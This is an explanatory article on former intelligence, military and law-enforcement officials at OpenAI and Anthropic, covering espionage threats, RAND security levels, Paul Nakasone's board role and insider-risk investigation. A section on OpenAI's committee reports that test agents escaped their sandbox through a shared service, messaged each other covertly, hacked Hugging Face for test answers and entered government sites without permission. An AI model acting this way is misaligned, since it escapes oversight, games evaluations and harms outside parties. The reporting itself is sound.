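# Former intelligence, military and security officials at AI companies

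## What AI companies guard, and what former security officials are hired to do

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have hired people from intelligence agencies, the armed forces and law enforcement. Here, a "security veteran" is anyone who held an intelligence, military, law-enforcement or other government security post before joining a company. Some sit on boards, while others guard buildings and networks, deal with government customers or only give advice. The usual explanation for the hiring is that the companies need protection from espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that presented the recruits at both companies as a defence against hostile governments. How much of the hiring this explains depends on what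 the companies have that a foreign state would want, and how it could get it.

### What there is to steal

The most obvious target is the model weights, the very long list of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Georgakopoulos (2026) points out in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that a thief would get much of the value of a multibillion-dollar investment without paying for it, and could run the model without its developer's restrictions. Weights are at least easy to locate, so a company can keep them on a small number of servers, ban them from laptops and monitor every route out.

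Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models, are much harder to locate because they are spread across code, chat messages, whiteboards and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines what protecting them would take. The paper comes from researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that has long worked on national security. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A year of such progress is therefore equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in computing power.

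Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more useful. A thief who had obtained the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model they trained from then on. Only a thief who already had chips, data and good engineers, or could sell to someone who did, would have benefited. Important secrets can also be short. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the core idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

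Companies also hold customer data and plans, such as unannounced models and release dates. Protecting undisclosed research findings became more urgent in 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies threatened existing cryptography. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an adversary with the same discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data.

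A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from inside the company, through distillation, which means collecting the model's outputs in bulk and training another model on them. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. Turnstiles and background checks do little to prevent distillation, because the rival only has to use the product.

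### How a company loses it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to access a company's secrets, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins. Four of the more common methods account for most of what comes up in the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

One is remote intrusion. In July 2026 a security start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes what appears to be the same episode as part of a bug-hunting program, in which outsiders look for weaknesses so that the company can fix them. So the intruders were friendly, but a hostile group could have tried the same accounts.

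A foreign intelligence service can also recruit an employee, either by paying them or by finding someone with a grievance or a cause. Or it can use blackmail. An agent asks for a small favour that looks harmless, then reveals that it was a serious breach, perhaps a crime, and threatens to expose the employee unless they keep helping. In the 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff.

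Instead of recruiting an existing employee, a patient intelligence service can train its own candidate to build a strong résumé and then apply for a job. Anthropic wrote in the same filing, which Constantin quotes, that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

AI companies can also expose secrets through carelessness. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of leading AI companies, describes three such lapses at Anthropic. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, before its planned announcement. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats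 with its bioweapon filters off* describes what seems to be the April incident. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, and the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it within a day of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

RAND's experts worried most about insiders who are bribed, planted in the company or, above all, simply too talkative. But they also judged that an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, bad configurations and departing staff. A former counterintelligence officer may be the right person to spot a planted applicant, but a company does not need one to fix its publishing system.

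### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

The best-documented early loss at OpenAI occurred in early 2023, when a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and stole details from an online forum where employees discussed its latest technologies. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, gave the first detailed account, relying on two people familiar with the incident. The hacker obtained some algorithmic secrets but not the model weights, because the breach did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

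Executives told staff about the hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They took the intruder for a private person and knew of no link to another state, so they saw no danger to national security.

Some employees were less sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programs on the safety of future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. The executives may well have been right about the hacker, and nothing in the account contradicts them, but they reached their conclusion without asking the government agency best placed to check it. Working out who is behind an intrusion and whom they work for is a large part of a counterintelligence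 officer's job.

### RAND's five security levels

How secure a company is depends on who is attacking it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, therefore defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money available for a single operation, and matches a security level to each. The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduces the scale and extends it to algorithmic secrets.

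| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Largest operation assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with less money but real access |
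| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

RAND makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. It says a level 3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one could plausibly claim a level 5 system would stop most operations at that level. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount a level 4 operation more than 100 times a year.

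*Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies at about level 3 in mid-2026, but noted that Anthropic had adopted at least one level 4 measure, which lets only approved programs run on its machines. In December, according to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that two people familiar with security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both firms' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought they could do much more and should be made to.

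Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint, and a rating that reaches the public through anonymous sources deserves some caution. Anthropic gave stronger evidence in a risk report of August 2026, where it described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer could yet meet that standard. A company has little to gain from understating its own defences, so it seems safe to conclude that these firms can probably keep out most criminals but probably not a determined government.

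Moving up the scale would be expensive. Rosen's list of measures in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of models. She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. RAND likewise doubts that a company could reach levels 4 and 5 entirely on its own. Parts of level 5 are still being worked out. The first revision of a detailed specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dates from 2026.

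### Two working cultures

Much of the difficulty is cultural, because AI researchers are used to being rewarded for openness. They present results at conferences, discuss work over dinner and take what they know with them when they change employers. Many are unsure which details of their work are secret and which they could publish. Investigators from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that some staff at leading AI companies took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. They also said that a security official at one company saw no sign of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. A security veteran should not make that kind of mistake, since spies normally hide what they have stolen. Gladstone would not name the companies, and habits have tightened since.

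Intelligence agencies assume that somebody is trying to get in and that somebody inside may already be helping. Before a person sees classified information, the government investigates their background and grants or refuses a security clearance. Under the need-to-know rule, also called compartmentalisation, people with a clearance still get only the information their own work requires, which limits what any one traitor can give away. Agencies also monitor employees for odd behaviour, such as opening files unrelated to their job. Counterintelligence officers try to find and stop the foreign service behind an attempted breach.

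RAND's scale for protecting algorithmic secrets moves gradually from the culture of research to that of intelligence. At level 2, teams informally limit sensitive work to those who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, screening of new staff and software that flags unusual behaviour. At level 4, employees report certain relationships, accept limits on foreign travel and are checked when they leave secure rooms, and the company may plant false information to trace a leak. Level 5 adds government clearances or something equivalent, and living quarters on site. Much of this would be hard on a researcher whose best ideas come from combining several lines of work, since at level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

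The 20 experts RAND consulted split partly along professional lines. Those from intelligence mostly thought shielded, soundproofed rooms were essential against a hostile state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Almost all agreed that insiders and human spying were among the main risks. The experts were judging what attackers could do rather than counting actual thefts, so their views cannot settle how much of the intelligence culture a company should adopt.

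That culture also works less well than its admirers sometimes suggest. RAND's own examples of recruited insiders include Ana Montes, a US military intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba out of conviction, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow. Both had clearances and worked for years in organisations responsible for catching spies. A private company also lacks some of an agency's freedom in hiring. The Star notes that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to reject job applicants because of their nationality.

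### Four kinds of hire

A past employer such as the CIA or the Army is a poor guide to what a person does next. A former official's influence on any of these problems depends on what the new job allows them to decide.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Directors vote on who runs the company and can press management to improve security, even if that means spending more or slowing research. Security employees, rather than directors, run investigations and decide who may enter a room. One of them is Aristedes Mahairas, formerly of the FBI, who became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in 2025. These employees deal much more directly with threats such as bribed engineers and fake applicants, but executives can overrule them.

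Employees in government business or policy help the company win public contracts or argue its case to the officials who write the rules. Their knowledge of how ministries buy things may matter more than their knowledge of intelligence work. Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, is one example. Outside advisers have the least formal power. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council, but the company does not have to follow his advice.

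## Paul Nakasone on OpenAI's board

On 13 June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board of directors. Until that February he had run both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which defends the American military's computer networks and attacks those of adversaries. According to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*, Nakasone was leading the Army's branch of Cyber Command when President Trump picked him for the two posts in 2018. He kept them under President Biden.

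In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) credited Nakasone with a pivotal role in creating Cyber Command, which he led for longer than anyone else. He also served with cyber units in the United States, South Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan. Few people can know more about how a well-funded state breaks into a network. The attackers at the top of RAND's scale look a lot like the organisations he used to command.

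### Why OpenAI wanted him

OpenAI said that Nakasone would help it protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data from increasingly sophisticated attacks. It did not mention algorithmic secrets, although a hacker had stolen details of some of them the year before. It also hoped he would help it understand how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks against hackers, which has more to do with finding uses for OpenAI's technology than with guarding it.

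OpenAI had other reasons to want a director with a reassuring reputation. In November 2023 its board had abruptly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. The new board was still filling its seats in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the "superalignment" team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. As PBS reported, Leike accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products", and the company disbanded the team.

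Less than ten days later, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee of the board (Fortune, 2024). Nakasone joined the committee when he became a director. The superalignment team had done technical research, whereas a board committee reviews other people's work and plans, so several news reports were misleading when they said the committee replaced the team. A retired general could help the committee review that work, but could not do the research that Sutskever and Leike had left behind.

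The appointment also addressed a different worry from the one Leike had raised. Leike doubted that OpenAI was taking enough care over what it built, while Nakasone's expertise was in stopping outsiders from stealing or damaging it. OpenAI tends to cover both with the phrase "safety and security". The two do overlap, and would overlap a great deal by 2026, but in June 2024 a reader could easily have mistaken a security appointment for an answer to the safety researchers.

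### Snowden's charge of betrayal

The best-known attack on the appointment came the next day from Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013. Roytburg (2024) reported in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision* that Snowden told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. He called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He wrote that there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, but did not state it. Presumably he meant that OpenAI would help the agency access what people type into ChatGPT. He had already criticised the company in 2023 for keeping its training data and models from the public.

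Snowden's documents dated from the time of an earlier NSA director, Keith Alexander, who later joined Amazon's board. But Nakasone had publicly defended the law behind one of the main programs they exposed, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the US government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Since those foreigners sometimes write to Americans, the agencies collect some Americans' messages too, and civil-liberties groups object to warrantless searches of that material.

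Nakasone argued for renewing the law in January 2023, at a public forum held by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Congress renewed it in April 2024, two months before he joined OpenAI. In a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, he acknowledged that the NSA bought commercial records of internet traffic, including some from within the United States. The records showed which computers had connected to each other, but not what anyone had written. So it is reasonable to think that an intelligence agency would be interested in the logs of a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people.

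The claim that Nakasone's appointment would give the agency those logs is much harder to support. A retired director cannot order the NSA to collect anything. The government also does not need an ally on the board to use Section 702, because a company covered by the law has to comply whoever its directors are. Snowden offered no evidence that Nakasone had arranged access to user data or intended to.

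A more modest version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Companies have some choice about how hard they contest government demands, what they volunteer about suspicious users and which intelligence agencies they accept as customers. A director with Nakasone's background might make OpenAI more cooperative on all three without breaking any law, and the public would probably never hear about it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, drily said he expected mass surveillance to be the biggest application of AI, so hiring a former head of the NSA made sense. His worry was about what OpenAI might build, which does not depend on anyone secretly handing over chat logs.

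The appointment also had defenders. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said Nakasone's "unparalleled experience" in cybersecurity would help the company pursue its mission. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that nobody in the security community was more respected.

In a short statement in OpenAI's announcement of his appointment, Nakasone said that the company's mission fitted his values and his experience of public service. He said he looked forward to helping make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, "safe and beneficial to people around the world". He did not discuss surveillance when he joined, or say in the statement how he would weigh a request from his former agency against the privacy of OpenAI's users.

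### The powers of a director

Both the hopes and the fears about Nakasone assume that directors have a good deal of influence, and in some ways they do. They choose the chief executive, approve major decisions and can demand explanations from management. If a general who used to run the NSA tells executives that their defences are too weak, they will find it awkward to ignore him.

Nakasone has one vote on a board that meets only from time to time, and employees do the daily work of security. He also learns most of what he knows about the company from the executives he is supposed to oversee. A good director deals with this partly by asking for more information, and an experienced intelligence officer may be better than most at noticing when an answer is incomplete.

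Even the power to dismiss the chief executive has proved weaker than it looks. The directors who removed Altman in 2023 had the legal authority to do so, but he was back within days. Inside Philanthropy notes that Adam D'Angelo, who heads the question-and-answer site Quora, is the only member of that board who still has a seat. A director who remembers the episode will probably spend a long time on persuasion before trying to force anything.

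According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business, OpenAI Group, since October 2025. The Group is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Nakasone sits on both boards, as do nearly all the Foundation's directors, so he helps supervise a board he belongs to.

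Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and AI-policy advocates, is bothered by this overlap. It regards the restructuring as a loss for the public but sees value in one of the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached. When the Group's directors decide a matter of safety or security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. So if Nakasone called for a security measure that would slow research and cost a great deal, his colleagues could not properly object that it would hurt investors. They could still argue that the matter was not one of safety or security, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides which matters are.

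### From an advisory panel to a power of delay

Nakasone's expertise has the most formal weight on the Safety and Security Committee, which has changed a lot since it began. OpenAI set it up on 28 May with Taylor as chair, and the other directors on it were Altman, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, as chief executive, was therefore helping to review his own company's safety practices. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* adds that some employees were also members, including the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight.

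The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to produce its first set. A couple of weeks before it appointed Nakasone, OpenAI also said it would consult John Carlin, formerly of the Justice Department, and Rob Joyce, who had been the NSA's cybersecurity director while Nakasone ran the agency.

Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman and Taylor as members. Both were gone by 16 September, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee of four, with Kolter as chair alongside D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Management would brief the committee on safety tests before each major release. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a model until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. Fortune (2024) rightly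 treated this as a real increase in power, since the earlier committee could only advise.

By then the committee had finished its 90-day review, and OpenAI said it was adopting the recommendations. The company would divide up information more strictly internally and hire more people to watch for attacks around the clock. It was also considering a centre through which AI companies could warn one another about threats. The committee had already reviewed the safety tests for o1, a model OpenAI was then releasing, and the standards the company had used to judge whether o1 was ready.

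The 2025 restructuring left most of this in place. Kolter told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee would keep its existing authorities. It became a committee of the Foundation, and Kolter gave up any seat on the Group's board, though he may attend its meetings and see its safety information. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements with the attorneys general also provided for a contractual right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract. The committee can stop a release or require changes to reduce a risk.

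In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) until 2021. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will now recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI. The Foundation named Kolter as chair but did not list the other members. If nobody from the 2024 committee has left, the members are now Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano. Nakasone is very likely still a member. Fortune described him as one in November 2025, and OpenAI still listed him as a Foundation director in June 2026.

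Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they could verify. Outsiders can verify little of either for the committee he had just joined.

### How the committee has used its powers

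The clearest evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information before a final review had also delayed models many other times, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

The committee does more than rubber-stamp releases, and it seems to have caused more delays by asking questions than by using its formal powers. One would expect an experienced director to have this kind of influence. In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say which models were late, for how long, what the problem was or which members raised the concerns. The concerns could have come from Kolter himself, who knows far more about machine learning than Nakasone does.

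Two months later, OpenAI's own software caused a security disaster in the field Nakasone knew from running Cyber Command. The company was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside sealed-off environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in a shared internal service and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

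OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. The first message dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity later that month. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious behaviour to the hacking tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed the shared service on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it without realising what the messages meant, because the leaders handling the outage had not heard about them. The tests resumed, and the agents soon found another way out. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

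It is unclear whether anybody told the committee about the earlier warnings. If the people in charge of the response did not understand them, a director who depends on briefings had little chance of doing so. Nakasone might well have recognised the significance of a covert channel and a string of stolen passwords, but only if somebody had shown them to him. Not For Private Gain adds that the committee's members are all part-time and that there is no public sign of any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. That seems a serious weakness, because Nakasone may have nobody to find things out for him, whereas the director of an intelligence agency has thousands of people doing so.

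The committee had a more visible role after the incident. OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the company's review, for which OpenAI also brought in outside advisers. Management was regularly briefing the committee on strict new controls that were slowing research, but OpenAI did not say whether the committee had asked for those controls or was only told about them.

The committee's role in the training pauses that followed is harder to find, because OpenAI's announcement does not mention the committee or any director. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the pauses to the Hugging Face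 incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities in the most dangerous category the company recognises.

According to the same announcement, OpenAI's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. Directors can insist that such a system exists and ask whether people follow it, but they cannot take part in a decision that has to be made that quickly.

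OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to be surer that it would not take unauthorised actions while doing so.

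The committee could have been involved in that delay. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. But the company presented the delay as a judgement by its safety staff. A pause in training is less closely related to the committee's best-documented power, holding back a finished model. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents when Сизов wrote, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

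### Nakasone's own influence

No public record ties a particular decision at OpenAI to Nakasone. The documents establish that he joined the board and the committee in June 2024, was on the committee when it completed its first review, and was still a director two years later. Anything else about his influence is inference, some of it better supported than the rest.

The strongest case for Nakasone's influence concerns the security recommendations of September 2024. Soon after he arrived, OpenAI adopted the practice of dividing up information inside the company, a milder form of the need-to-know rule he had worked under for decades. He very likely expressed an opinion on this. However, his committee had begun its review before he joined, with OpenAI's head of security as a member and another former NSA official as an adviser. The advice was also ordinary, since almost any competent consultant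 would have told a company that had lost secrets from an internal forum to restrict access to it.

Nakasone may have mattered more in private. If OpenAI suffered another intrusion like the one in 2023, he could tell its executives which officials to call and what to ask them. It is not publicly known whether they have used him this way. His contacts could also help OpenAI win government business, but that has not been proven.

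Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in its first annual report on its mission when the committee delayed models and why, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. It has also asked for the board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. Three researchers dismissed in October 2026 also addressed a letter to the committee. The report and resolution would reveal much more about the committee, but outsiders would probably need the minutes to learn what Nakasone himself argued for.

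## Former FBI and CIA staff in OpenAI's security team

OpenAI's security employees do the daily work that Nakasone can only ask about. The best known of them is Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI hired him in August 2025 as global head of corporate security.

### From the FBI to corporate security

According to *Aristedes Mahairas*, a biography on the website of AIPLA, an association of patent lawyers, Mahairas was a New York City police officer before he joined the FBI in 1996. He also has a law degree. According to *About Aristedes Mahairas*, he worked undercover in New York early on. Many of his later posts concerned terrorism, and he spent time in Athens as the FBI's legal attaché. In 2015 the FBI's director put him in charge of the New York office's Special Operations/Cyber Division. While running it, he told Business Insider that cyber attacks were a "cheap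 and deniable means to a worrisome end" and described the threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

He has dealt with both informants and hackers, which is useful at a company that has to worry about both. He must have left the FBI in about 2020, some five years before OpenAI hired him.

The corporate security team protects OpenAI's employees and executives. It also supports the company's work with government. OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*, an advertisement for a post on the team, describes a job building and managing secure facilities for work with government partners and running the staff checks that the government requires. A former agent who knows how such facilities work could help OpenAI keep spies out, win government contracts or both, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which mattered more.

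At least one other FBI veteran joined the team before Mahairas. *Patrick G*, a profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, describes a former FBI supervisory agent who became OpenAI's vice-president of corporate security in 2023. *Daniel F*, also on The Org, describes an agent who left the FBI in September 2022 and joined OpenAI in July 2023. The site's *Mark J* profile describes the team's director, another former FBI supervisory agent, and its *John G* profile describes a former Irish police officer who runs corporate security in Europe and Asia from Dublin.

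Three of these four worked in security at Twitter between leaving government and joining OpenAI. LinkedIn hired the vice-president to run its corporate security in 2011. Technology companies were therefore hiring former FBI staff for security jobs long before the race to build AI, and some of OpenAI's hiring looks like what any large company does once its executives are famous and its office is a likely target for break-ins.

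The public knows much less about the recruits from the CIA. Constantin recounts that in November 2026 the Financial Times, citing a person familiar with OpenAI's plans, reported that the company had hired from the agency. The recruits are unnamed, and it is unclear how many there are or what they do. Their roles matter because the CIA employs people with very different skills. An officer who used to recruit foreign agents would know what persuades an employee to spy, while an analyst of Russian politics might never have run an investigation. The same report gave slightly more detail about Anthropic, whose intelligence recruits watch for risks among its own staff.

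### Dane Stuckey and the technical side

A different group is responsible for securing OpenAI's networks, and its leaders came largely from industry. Dane Stuckey joined as chief information security officer in October 2024. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reports that he had spent more than ten years in senior security jobs at Palantir, including more than six in the equivalent post. Palantir sells data-analysis software to customers that include armies and intelligence agencies, so he would have been used to demanding customers and capable attackers.

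Stuckey's years at Palantir, a government contractor, do not alone make him a security veteran in the sense used here, and it is unclear whether he ever worked for the government itself. heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI* noted that Matt Knight stayed on as OpenAI's head of security when Stuckey arrived. Knight had previously co-founded a cybersecurity research start-up, according to *Matt Knight*, a profile from the security training institute SANS. He contributed to OpenAI's first detailed public account of how it protects model weights.

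### What an insider-risk investigator does

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access will steal, leak or sabotage, on purpose or not. It is hard to investigate because most of what a thief inside the company does looks like ordinary work. OpenAI has described the investigator's job in two advertisements. The earlier one, for an insider-risk investigator, had been open since at least January 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers*. The later one, *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, was on the company's website in July 2026 and concerns unreleased products and confidential hardware.

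The investigator starts with records. The 2026 advertisement mentions door-entry and visitor logs, activity on laptops and other devices, purchasing and shipping documents, data from collaboration tools, communications metadata (who contacted whom and when), and information from public sources. Any one record is of little use alone, so the investigator has to compare them.

Next, the investigator decides what behaviour would look suspicious. In the earlier advertisement, OpenAI wanted someone to develop "insider threat indicators" but gave no examples, presumably because a thief could read them too. It also asked for experience with two kinds of software that illustrate how such indicators work. One gathers logs from many systems and raises an alert when they match a rule. The other, user behaviour analytics, models each person's usual behaviour and flags departures from it.

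An engineer who works office hours on a voice product might come in at midnight, open files about a new training method and copy several gigabytes to a private account. Each action could be innocent, since the engineer might be changing teams or helping a friend on another project, but the combination deserves a closer look. Software that flags unusual behavior is hard to use on AI researchers because many of them keep odd hours, switch projects and move very large files for legitimate reasons. An investigator who pursued every alert would annoy staff and probably catch nobody.

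If the activity still looks suspicious, the investigator opens an inquiry with the legal and human-resources departments. The 2026 advertisement asks for written procedures for handling evidence and deciding when to pass a case upwards. A former FBI agent should be good at this part. Carelessly gathered evidence may be useless in a later dismissal or trial, and confronting a suspect too early gives them time to delete evidence.

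The last step is to fix whatever made the incident possible. The investigator looks for activity that no log captured and oversees data-loss prevention, which includes software that stops employees from, for example, emailing source code to a private address. Investigators also don't wait for an alert to start a search. They guess how somebody might steal a prototype, then check the records for signs that anyone has tried.

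OpenAI asked for three years' experience in the earlier advertisement and at least eight in the later one. In the later one, it also named counterintelligence as a suitable background and offered $288,000 to $425,000 a year plus shares, far more than the FBI pays its agents.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises a report by the technology publication The Information, OpenAI's security staff look for leakers with a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. They paste in a news article containing leaked information, and the program finds files or channels with the same information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Access to a document is weak evidence that someone leaked it, especially if hundreds of people could open it.

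The method would find an employee who had warned a journalist about a danger as readily as one working for a foreign state. Telling the two apart takes judgement about motives and harm. The distinction became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

### The promise to the White House

OpenAI wrote in the earlier advertisement that it was hiring an investigator "as a part of our commitment to the White House". It almost certainly meant the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and six other companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. One of these was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights.

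The promise carried no penalty, and the job OpenAI advertised covered the company's assets in general, not only model weights. Still, the promise shows the government influencing how OpenAI watches its own staff almost a year before Nakasone joined the board. The government got this public promise by asking for it, without needing a former official inside the company.

### What the controls stop, and what they cost

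Investigators mostly learn of incidents after they happen, so OpenAI also tries to make theft difficult. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which OpenAI published on 5 June 2024, describes several of the company's barriers.

One was internet access "denied by default", which meant that computers in the research environment could connect only to addresses on an approved list. A hacker or dishonest employee would struggle to send the weights out. Researchers who need an outside tool or dataset that is not on the list have to wait for somebody to add it. OpenAI acknowledged that research sometimes required exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate. Approved routes can also have flaws. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents got onto the internet through a shared internal service before attacking Hugging Face.

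Another rule required more than one person to approve access to the storage that held model weights, so a foreign intelligence service would have to deceive or recruit several people instead of one. Permission also expired unless the employee renewed it, which limits the permissions that employees tend to accumulate as they change jobs. OpenAI used its GPT-4 model to suggest the narrowest permission that would suffice, and people checked the suggestions.

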